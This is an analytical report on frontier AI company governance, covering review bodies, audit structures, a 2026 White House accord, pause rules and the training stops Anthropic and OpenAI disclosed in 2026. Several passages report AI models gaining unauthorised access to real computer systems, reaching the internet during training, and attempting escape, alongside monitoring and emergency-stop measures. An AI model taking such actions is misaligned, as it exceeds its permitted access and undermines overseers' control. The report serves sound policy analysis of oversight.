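This argument is suspect because every developer could use it to justify every launch. Suppose six companies each sell a capable model, and an attacker needs only one. The yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1% if no such model is on the market and 3% if at least one is. If any single company withdrew its model, the attacker could still use one of the other five, so each company could truthfully claim that its marginal risk was zero. Yet together the six models triple the risk, so it makes sense to require approval from people who do not run the company.

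However, Anthropic doesn't specify who decides whether marginal risk plays a major role. Presumably the chief executive and the officer do, since they run the process. They could avoid the extra step by arguing mainly that the safeguards are strong and mentioning rivals only in passing.

Another weakness is timing, because the board and the trust approve risk reports rather than launches, and Anthropic publishes those reports every three to six months. If it published one on 1 March and released a new model on 1 April, the next report might not appear until 1 September, after customers had used the model for five months. Anthropic would have to publish a separate analysis at launch if the model was significantly more capable than its predecessors, but the policy does not explicitly require joint approval of that analysis. It also does not specify what would happen to a model already on sale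 if the trust then refused to approve the report. A drafter could fix this by making approval a condition of release.

### Staff as a check

Anthropic shares the final, unredacted risk report with at least 200 employees. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance received it. They now get a version with minimal redactions, because Anthropic decided some information was too sensitive for a fast-growing company to share so widely.

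Two hundred readers are still far harder to mislead than a board of directors, since many of them will have worked on the models. They can compare the full report with the public one and object if the redactions hide something important. But Anthropic doesn't say who chooses the 200. A group drawn mostly from the safety teams would be a better check than a group of senior managers.

An employee who thinks the company has broken its policy can report this anonymously or by name. Anthropic has set out what should follow:

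- Staff have a choice of recipients, including the officer and at least one executive who does not report to the officer.
- If the report is about the officer's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a member of the board.
- Anthropic investigates promptly, corrects any breach it confirms, and records what it found.
- The board receives quarterly updates on all reports, including those that Anthropic did not substantiate.
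- If Anthropic confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it notifies the board promptly and "may" tell the public.

Anthropic also promises to protect anyone who makes a report from retaliation. Non-disparagement agreements forbid people from criticising a company, and Anthropic promises not to use them to stop people raising safety concerns in public.

The quarterly updates are the most useful part, because they stop managers from burying a complaint by finding it unproven. A complaint about the officer must reach a director. The obvious omission is a similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who is the officer's boss and makes the same decisions. Public notice is also optional, so outsiders could not conclude from Anthropic's silence that nobody had found a serious breach.

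### Three lines of defence

Other industries have had decades to work out who should check whom, and they most commonly use the three lines of defence model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies this model to AI companies.

The first line is the people who make the product and manage its risks day to day. At an AI company, these are the researchers and product managers, up to the executive in charge of research. The second line, usually risk managers and lawyers, helps and challenges the first. They may write the rules for testing and then check whether a team followed them. The third line is internal audit, which is independent of management. It examines the work of the other two and reports directly to the board.

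The third line, internal audit, exists because most directors work part-time and learn about the company mainly from the executives they are supposed to supervise. An executive who wants to launch a model can present only the tests that went well. Internal auditors can read the other results and report them to the directors, and as employees they have better access than most outsiders.

Anthropic's arrangements only partly fit the three lines model. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions about AI models, which is management's job, and also monitors compliance and interprets the rules. So the officer could end up judging complaints about decisions he or she approved. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy and a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its procedures. These reviews perform part of the third line's role, but the policy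 doesn't provide for an internal audit team that answers to the board.

In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation used the model. It spread fastest after the financial crisis of 2007–2008, when regulators were looking for ways to prevent another failure of risk management. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence for internal audit alone is slightly better. In one survey of 37 audit chiefs at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of units that had not been audited. However, the sample was small, and the survey measured perceived rather than actual changes in risk.

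The model can also fail in several well-known ways. People in the first line often earn more by taking risks than by reducing them. The second line may lack the expertise to challenge them, or see only what they choose to show. With so many people checking, each may assume that somebody else has found the problem. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, adds that senior managers can capture the auditors and that audits slow a company down, but he still thinks developers should have internal auditors. This seems right, since evidence is lacking partly because it is hard to run experiments on whole companies, and directors need to hear from somebody other than the chief executive even without survey evidence.

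Internal auditors could leave the hardest technical questions for later. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of audit. Audits of a model's abilities need scarce specialists, can delay a release and go out of date quickly as people find new ways round the safeguards. Audits of surrounding systems, such as logging and access controls, cost less and stay valid longer. Audits of governance cost the least, and their results stay valid longest because decision rights change less often than models. An auditor could check, for each of the last five launches, whether the right people received the evidence and had time to read it, and whether anyone overrode them.

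Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that developers were getting assurance of this kind. Most outside assessments covered particular abilities or security controls. The EU's Code of Practice goes further by requiring signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

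On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which resembles the three lines of defence. It is better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

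The accord has one page of text and one of signatures. It starts from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models are to set up four layers of controls and audits.

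| Layer in the accord | Nearest part of the three-lines model |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | First line |
| An internal team that ensures the controls work and that the company fixes any problems | Second line, or third if the team is independent of management |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work | External assurance, which is outside the three lines |
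| An independent committee of the board that oversees the other layers and receives their reports | The board |

The accord's description of the second layer is ambiguous. It requires companies to "empower" the internal team but not to make it independent of the executives whose controls it checks. The fourth layer mentions reports from "internal and external auditors", which suggests that the team is meant to be internal audit. In that case the accord has no separate second line (a risk department), but if the team is meant to be an ordinary risk department, the accord has no third line (internal audit). A company could satisfy the wording with either kind of team, but only an independent team would give the board a source of information that the chief executive does not control.

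The external auditor makes the accord stronger than a purely internal scheme. Schuett describes a similar proposal for banks, in which outside auditors and government supervisors form a fourth line of defense. But the accord leaves out the supervisors, so an auditor who found a serious fault would report it to the company's own board.

None of the four layers has a stated power to refuse. The committee must provide oversight, receive reports and ensure that the company fixes the reported problems. Depending on how assertive it is, the committee could interpret this last duty as a right to delay a launch or accept a promise to fix the problem later. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has more explicit authority.

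The accord also includes no penalty for breaking it, no deadline for creating the four layers, and no requirement that companies publish the auditors' findings. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no means of enforcement. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

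Reactions to the accord were mixed. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight. Londono (2026) considers the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, but one that leaves questions open. Zuckerberg and Amodei both called the accord a start. Basu (2026) contrasts Amodei's caution in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* with the response of presidential adviser David Sacks, who treated the matter as settled.

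The accord may still do some good, despite Wheeler's strong objection. Meta refused to sign the EU's Code in 2025 but has now promised outside audits and an independent board committee. It is easy to check whether a board committee exists, so if Meta or xAI has none in a year, anyone will be able to see that it has broken its promise, even though nobody can fine it.

### How independent the bodies are

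**OpenAI.** Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group depends on the company leadership it advises, which appoints the group, makes the final decision on each release and can decide without waiting for the group's view. OpenAI's document for regulators is vaguer. It states that a model "may be approved" if the remaining risk is acceptable, but not who approves it, and refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details.

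OpenAI's reply, in effect, is that the board has final authority. The Safety and Security Committee can demand information, and the board can reverse executives' decisions. That is a real safeguard if the directors hear about a disagreement in time. OpenAI could help ensure that they do by promising to tell the committee, before launch, whenever its leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

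Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee has ever used its power to stop a release. When the Associated Press asked Kolter in November 2025, he declined to say because the committee's proceedings are confidential. By McKee's standard this is a serious gap. A committee that had delayed two launches in three years would be much more reassuring than one that had never objected, and OpenAI could publish the number of delayed launches without revealing anything about the models.

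The New York Times reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began breaking into outside systems. According to Duball's summary, company emails showed executives pressing for faster testing. Neither Duball nor Basu mentions a recommendation from the advisory group, so the episode is evidence that executives put pressure on staff, but not that they formally overrode the group. The day the report was published, Sam Altman said OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

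A month earlier, the Financial Times had reported that OpenAI had dismantled its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models had reached a dangerous threshold. Bilge (2026), in *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, a post for the campaign group ControlAI, took this as a sign that the company was not ready for its own models. OpenAI's later safety document for GPT-6.2 models still covers the same Tracked Categories, so other staff have presumably taken over the work. But an advisory group relies on the evidence it receives, so a reorganisation can weaken it without changing its formal powers.

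OpenAI's history also shows that formal powers have limits. In November 2023 its board used its strongest power and dismissed Altman. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it had not explained its reasons well enough to keep the support it needed. A review body that expects to refuse something important should probably be ready to publish its reasons and cite a standing rule.

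Google DeepMind's framework allows the general release of a model that has reached a dangerous threshold only after the "appropriate" governance body has judged the safety argument adequate. It does not specify which council is the appropriate body, whether one council can block a release that another supports, or whether Google's chief executive can overrule them all.

Google DeepMind says the councils have different jobs. The Responsibility and Safety Council, led by two DeepMind executives, checks projects against Google's AI principles, while the AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, concentrates on extreme risks. Having several councils may well catch more problems, but it leaves unclear who can stop a launch. A sentence naming the person or council that makes the final decision would remove most of that doubt. All of the councils are also inside Google. In 2021 the Wall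 Street Journal reported that Google had ended years of talks about giving DeepMind a more independent legal structure.

A board committee can restrain a chief executive only if he cannot replace its members. Zuckerberg controls about 61% of the votes at Meta, enough to elect the whole board, and Musk has similar control over xAI through its parent company, SpaceX. Both men can therefore replace the members of the independent committees they promised in the accord.

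In May 2025, NPR reported from company documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments of product changes and was considering doing the same for AI safety. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human experts for new and complex issues. That is reasonable if Meta can tell which decisions are low-risk, but decisions with unrecognised risks will also appear to be low-risk.

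Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public tests whether its unusual structure can survive investors who want profits. According to Lichtenberg's account of the stock market filing, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a single share, held through a company that belongs to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote. Ordinary shareholders will have almost no say. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days, but the trust's power has no end date.

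This protects Anthropic from outside pressure to release a model early. If a pause cut the share price in half, investors could sell their shares but could not vote the directors out. Anthropic argued similarly when it announced the trust in 2023, saying that directors chosen by people with no financial stake would be better placed to balance the public interest against profit.

The structure does much less to protect the public from the founders. The two people who approve an ordinary risk report are Amodei and Kaplan, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Both are among the seven founders who control most shareholder votes, and each owns a large stake that a delayed launch might make less valuable. They may be entirely sincere about safety, and they have pledged to give away most of that wealth, but they are not independent of each other or of the company.

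The trust is the main outside check. Its trustees have no shares to protect, and they can elect directors who would replace the chief executive. They can also ask for an outside review of a risk report. But their direct veto applies only when marginal risk plays a major role, and removing a chief executive is too drastic for most disagreements about a single model. Without shares, the trustees may also lack what McKee calls "something to lose", apart from their reputations.

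The trust itself is not completely secure, because under the arrangement Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change it without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' special share counts towards the supermajority, such a change would need the support of both the founders and some other stockholders.

### No body with a remit over jobs

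None of these bodies has a stated duty to review a model's effects on employment, because each reviews what its company's framework covers and no framework has a threshold for job losses. A new model that could replace half the world's call-centre workers but was no help with weapons or hacking could pass through every procedure described above without anyone having to mention the job losses. The accord does not fill this gap. Its first layer lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that break into computer systems.

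The bodies have a slightly larger role in addressing wider disruption. OpenAI's advisory group and Google DeepMind's councils can consider harmful manipulation. Anthropic's officer, board and trust receive reports on automated research, which could upset the global balance of power.

Anthropic's trust has the broadest mandate, since it exists to keep the company to its mission of benefiting humanity in the long term. Trustees worried about unemployment could elect directors who shared that worry. But this would be slow and indirect, and Anthropic has not promised to give the trustees any information about jobs.

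A developer could widen an existing body's remit without giving it a veto over every product that saves labour. For instance, before each major launch, it could send its board committee the usage data described earlier, broken down by occupation. The committee could have the right to demand a published response from the chief executive, and to postpone the launch for a fixed period if none arrived.

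## Setting rules for slowing or stopping training and release

A review body that can refuse a model also needs to know when to refuse it, so developers have written rules for when to slow, delay or stop training, internal use or release. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work for safety reasons in 2026, but they mostly made these decisions at the time, without a published rule that clearly required them.

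### The parts of a brake

A complete brake has five parts:

1. **Trigger:** the ability or event that sets it off.
2. **Evidence:** how sure the company must be, and what it does if the tests are inconclusive.
3. **Decision:** who orders the stop.
4. **Scope:** what stops.
5. **Ending:** what must be true before work restarts.

The evidence rule, which determines whether danger or safety has to be shown, is easy to overlook. Suppose tests leave a 30% chance that a model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. A company that has promised to stop if its model is dangerous would probably continue, because nobody has shown that it is, while a company that has promised to stop unless it can show the model is safe would have to halt.

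The stages a rule covers matter because each stage of a model's life carries different dangers. A model first learns from a large body of text (pretraining) and then by trial and error, earning rewards for success (reinforcement learning). Staff may use it for months before customers do. Halting a release protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't stop a thief from copying the weights or the model from breaking out of a test. Halting pretraining delays the next model but leaves the current one in use.

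### Anthropic's earlier promise

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic took the burden of proof on itself. If it could not show that a model was far enough below a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. The model would then need stricter protections against misuse and theft, which Anthropic called ASL-3. If these were not ready, three rules applied:

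- The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers.
- If no temporary measure was good enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one. If the danger was theft, it would delete the weights.
- Anthropic would not train another model of equal or greater ability. If a model in pretraining reached that level, Anthropic would pause the training until its protections against theft were in place and sufficient.

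This rule had all five parts. It was less strict than its reputation suggested, because temporary measures could avoid a stop and Anthropic expected that the harsher steps "should rarely be necessary".

There is no public sign that the rule ever stopped a training run. Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. The rule worked as a deadline for staff to finish the protections before the launch. Getting a company to prepare in time is arguably a better result than halting it.

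The promise also had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through two versions of the policy. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being close to causing a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version was much broader. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections, though it would then argue to the US government for regulation.

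### Why Anthropic withdrew it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the company's promise to pause. Anthropic feared that if it paused while less careful rivals carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit.

Williams and Freund also argue that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could mean very costly safeguards or a pause. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on the exit, they argue, it would have had a reason to claim that its own model added little risk. The first point gained some support in November 2026, when Anthropic declared, with no automatic pause at stake, that it had met its threshold for automated research.

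Williams and Freund, by contrast, think a pause would have been a credible signal that the risks were serious, and might have pushed governments to act. Calling the risk unacceptable in a report while releasing the model anyway would not have the same effect. They also argue that a company that blames a collective problem should press harder for regulation, the usual solution to such problems.

A more damaging criticism is that Anthropic withdrew the promise when it was close to restricting what the company could do. Version 2.2 required any model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress to have, at minimum, security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing its weights. In February, Anthropic turned this into a recommendation for the whole industry. Nine months later, it declared that it had met the successor to that threshold, and within three weeks it delayed a training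 run, partly to improve the security of its weights. The two thresholds are worded differently, and Anthropic could have used the exit, but the old promise would probably have become a serious constraint within the year.

The argument about rivals is sound for a long pause, since a company that stopped for two years might well lose its place at the frontier. It is weak for a pause of a month, which would not have that effect. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It could have kept a limited promise, such as to pause for up to three months whatever its rivals did, and made only a longer pause depend on them.

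### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with three commitments that apply only if its competitors are behind or take comparable precautions. The first two cover "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
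- **Competitors are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind. It will delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** It has strong evidence that a rival's measure reduces risk significantly more than its own, at a cost it could match. It will make a significant effort to catch up, but will not necessarily delay anything.

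The first commitment can end before anyone solves the safety problem. Suppose Anthropic needs nine months to make its model safe but has only a six-month lead. It must wait about six months. Once a rival catches up, Anthropic may proceed, even though its model still needs about three more months of work to be safe.

These commitments also reverse the old rule about evidence. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to treat a model more strictly when in doubt about it. Now the duty to delay depends on clear or strong evidence about other companies, which keep their best models and many of their precautions secret. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies, and in those cases it has no duty to delay.

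In the most likely situation, several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless, so neither of the first two commitments applies. That may already be the case. Anthropic has met its threshold, but its chief executive wrote in September that AI was starting to speed up AI research across the industry. This makes it hard to argue that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It would be just as hard to find strong evidence that every such competitor has contained the risk.

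If every developer adopted the second commitment, it would require each to stay careful when all were careful, but would leave each free to stay careless when all were careless. Both outcomes would be stable, so the commitment helps to preserve good behaviour but does not help to start it.

Since April 2026, Anthropic has stated in its policy that it might pause in other circumstances, and it now writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. This is a statement of intention, so nobody could find that Anthropic had broken it.

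### Conditions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework still contains a stronger rule. A model that reaches the High level in a Tracked Category needs adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough.

OpenAI's requirements also depend on its rivals' conduct, and it may lower them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. A careless rival can therefore free OpenAI from a stop that would otherwise apply, whereas Anthropic's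 stop begins only if its rivals are behind or careful.

The Critical rule was tested on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI determined that its unreleased model Astra "may" have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI continued some of Astra's training and testing under its strictest security, paused many other tasks until they met the same standard, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. One could describe this as compliance, because OpenAI had specified safeguards, or as a partial stop where the framework called for a full one. The word "may" also left it unclear whether the rule had been triggered.

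Google DeepMind's framework requires an internal body to approve the safety argument before a model is released. In the first version, from May 2024, the company wrote that it would pause development or release, or take further precautions, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. In a later version, it recommends some protections for the whole industry and warns that Google's own adoption may depend on whether others adopt them.

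In its 2025 framework, Meta promises not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out one of the framework's catastrophic scenarios, unless it can reduce the risk. It also promises to stop development if the model would "uniquely enable" such a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely," Meta would not have to stop developing a model if a rival already sells one that enables the same attack.

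| Rule | Trigger | Evidence | Who decides | What stops | What ends the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | A threshold crossed without the required safeguards | Doubt counts as crossing | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Release and further training | Adequate safeguards; for training, security alone |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Automated research, if rivals are behind or careful | Clear or strong evidence about rivals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Development and release, as needed | A strong safety argument, parity with careful rivals, or the loss of its lead |
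| OpenAI, 2025 | High or Critical ability | Test results and an internal group's advice | OpenAI's leadership | Release at High; development too at Critical | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | A threshold reached | A written safety argument | An internal council | General release | Approval of the argument |
| Meta, 2025 | Significant or unique help with a catastrophe | A risk assessment | Senior leaders | Release; development in the worst case | A lower level of risk |

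### The stops of 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed at least four stops.

The first two followed security incidents in July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, described cases in which the company's models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic had paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own. It had also paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), and some high-risk training had still not resumed.

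After the breach at Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. During the pause, it strengthened its research systems and extended its monitoring.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the third stop. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI now runs frontier training without live internet access.

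Reports differ on whether the fourth stop, which Anthropic announced on 30 November, applied to training or release. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) describes a delay of at least six weeks, during which more than 100 technical staff would move to work such as alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) and *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) also describe a delay in training. But *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports a pause on the general release of new advanced models, and *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also refers to release. Both accounts could be right, since a company can postpone training one model and hold back another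 that it has finished.

| Stop | Trigger | Scope | Duration | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, summer | Unauthorised access during tests | Cybersecurity tests of unreleased models; riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks, longer for some training | Company statement, 31 August |
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face breach; early evidence about Astra | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks; the largest run was still on hold on 18 August | Company statement, 18 August |
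| OpenAI, autumn | A research model's limited internet access | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Company account, November |
| Anthropic, winter | No specific incident; a "higher standard of safety" | Pretraining of the next model; by some accounts, general release of new advanced models | At least six weeks for training | Amodei's essay, 30 November |

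In every case, the public account comes from the company that stopped. When OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic held that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks after the July incidents. Outsiders could not have known this in mid-August, and they would find it just as hard to tell whether a company had ended a pause early.

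The stops show that a leading developer can halt important work for a few weeks without an agreement with its rivals. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of the November delay. One day's share price is weak evidence against the idea that investors will punish any delay.

Opinions of the summer pauses varied. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, who saw OpenAI's pause as a positive sign. She thinks pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, which does not require a fixed delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted something firmer, and in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) he calls for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Toner's approach avoids delay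 once the safety work is done, but only the company knows when that is, whereas Adler's would let others check.

### How fast a company can stop

OpenAI also wrote a standing rule for emergencies. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert indicates a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, they are supposed to pause the training run or test immediately, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Like Anthropic's old policy, this rule makes stopping the default when staff are unsure. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

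By November, OpenAI had a central system that could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. If the August limits still apply, detection and human judgment could take an hour before anyone gives that order. An AI agent can do a great deal of damage in that hour, so a company that wants to stop faster should automate more of the decision. Anthropic has done some of this, with a system that blocks apparent escape attempts and ends the task before alerting a person.

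### Amodei's plan for a slower frontier

When one company stops alone, its rivals can continue. In the summer, more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, including Anthropic's chief executive, signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow development if necessary. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) then set out a plan. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the heads of other companies soon joined Amodei's call.

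Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up AI research and because the Hugging Face breach had shown what a more capable swarm of misaligned agents might do. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Today's models do show the relevant behaviour, and he believes an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

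His plan has three steps. Companies would admit outside evaluators, firms in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. He warned that some coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

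In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed a federal law that would let the government block the training, internal use and release of models that posed an unacceptable risk. To slow development, the law would also bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. He still opposes a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. He does not say what evidence would lead it to that conclusion.

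As a first experiment, Anthropic itself will observe a 14-day waiting period. Suppose each new generation of models takes 120 days to build with help from the previous one. The wait would add at most 12% to that cycle, since the older model can keep helping during the wait. If AI later shortened the cycle to 30 days, the same wait could add up to 47%. A fixed waiting period therefore works as a speed limit should, slowing progress more as progress speeds up.

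In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how much time the measures would gain. His figures are medians from a model with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90-day wait for every improved model | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
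| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Because Anthropic's other research continues, he estimates that its six-week delay in pretraining would push back dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he suspects the true figure is slightly higher. The six-week figure is therefore a poor measure of how much the whole company will slow down.

Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, because he thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. Häggström (2026) is harsher in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h and Amodei's offer to slowing to 85. A 14-day wait for each model would total only 84 days even over six more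 generations.

Anthropic's 14-day promise is too short to make anyone much safer, and the company calls it a small step, but it may still be useful as practice. It is more specific than most promises about pace. However, it covers only a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic presumably decides which models do. A company could also divide one large improvement into several small ones, none of which seemed to trigger the promise. An outside evaluator with access to usage logs could check whether the company kept the rest of the promise.

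Amodei and Lifland also disagree about what a shared brake on AI development should measure. Amodei would block models that reach certain abilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research, because judging whether a model is safe enough involves contested decisions that the science cannot yet settle. Regulators could measure computing power more easily than safety, but a cap would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research.

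In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they obey a new law. This liability gives a developer a financial reason to slow down even where no rule requires it.

### OpenAI's proposal and Kaplan's reply

Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Altman and Brockman went further on 30 November by proposing that developers agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. To pass each limit, a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate. Pachocki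 suggested measuring progress by perplexity.

Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to the word that actually comes next. (Models really use tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) If the probabilities for N words are p₁ to p_N, the perplexity is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose the model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so the perplexity is 4. This is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing between four equally likely words each time. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

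Under such a scheme, developers might each agree not to train a model to score below 5 on a secret collection of text until they had shown that their safeguards worked. The measure takes little compute and improves smoothly, so a company could predict when a model would reach a limit. However, it does not directly show how a model compares with people at useful tasks. In 2022, Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next word than even a small version of GPT-3, which nobody would call superhuman. The limits would therefore have to be set far better than the human score, and someone would have to work out which scores were dangerous.

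Kaplan, who led a 2020 study of how prediction improves with computing power, replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

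The last and most serious objection is that reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. A company near the limit could stop improving its pretraining, put all its resources into reinforcement learning and stay within the rules as its model grew more dangerous. The summer's worrying behaviour also came to light during tests and reinforcement learning. A company could game the measure more directly by deliberately making a model predict the chosen text badly. A shared limit would probably need several measures, including tests of what a model can do over days of work.

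### Social disruption as a trigger

None of the four stops in 2026 was a response to lost jobs, propaganda or a shift in power. The written rules come slightly closer to covering these risks, through Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation and Anthropic's for automated research. Anthropic considered persuasion in its 2025 policy but left it out because it thought the ability was "not yet sufficiently understood". No framework has a rule under which unemployment could trigger a slowdown or stop.

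The proposals for shared limits are also not based on economic harm. Amodei lists "serious economic disruption" among the risks of AI but not among his two reasons for slowing down, although he hopes that the extra time would allow more public debate. Lifland's estimates show that a waiting period would delay the automation of office work, but only as a side effect, and the period would end on the same day regardless of how many people were out of work.

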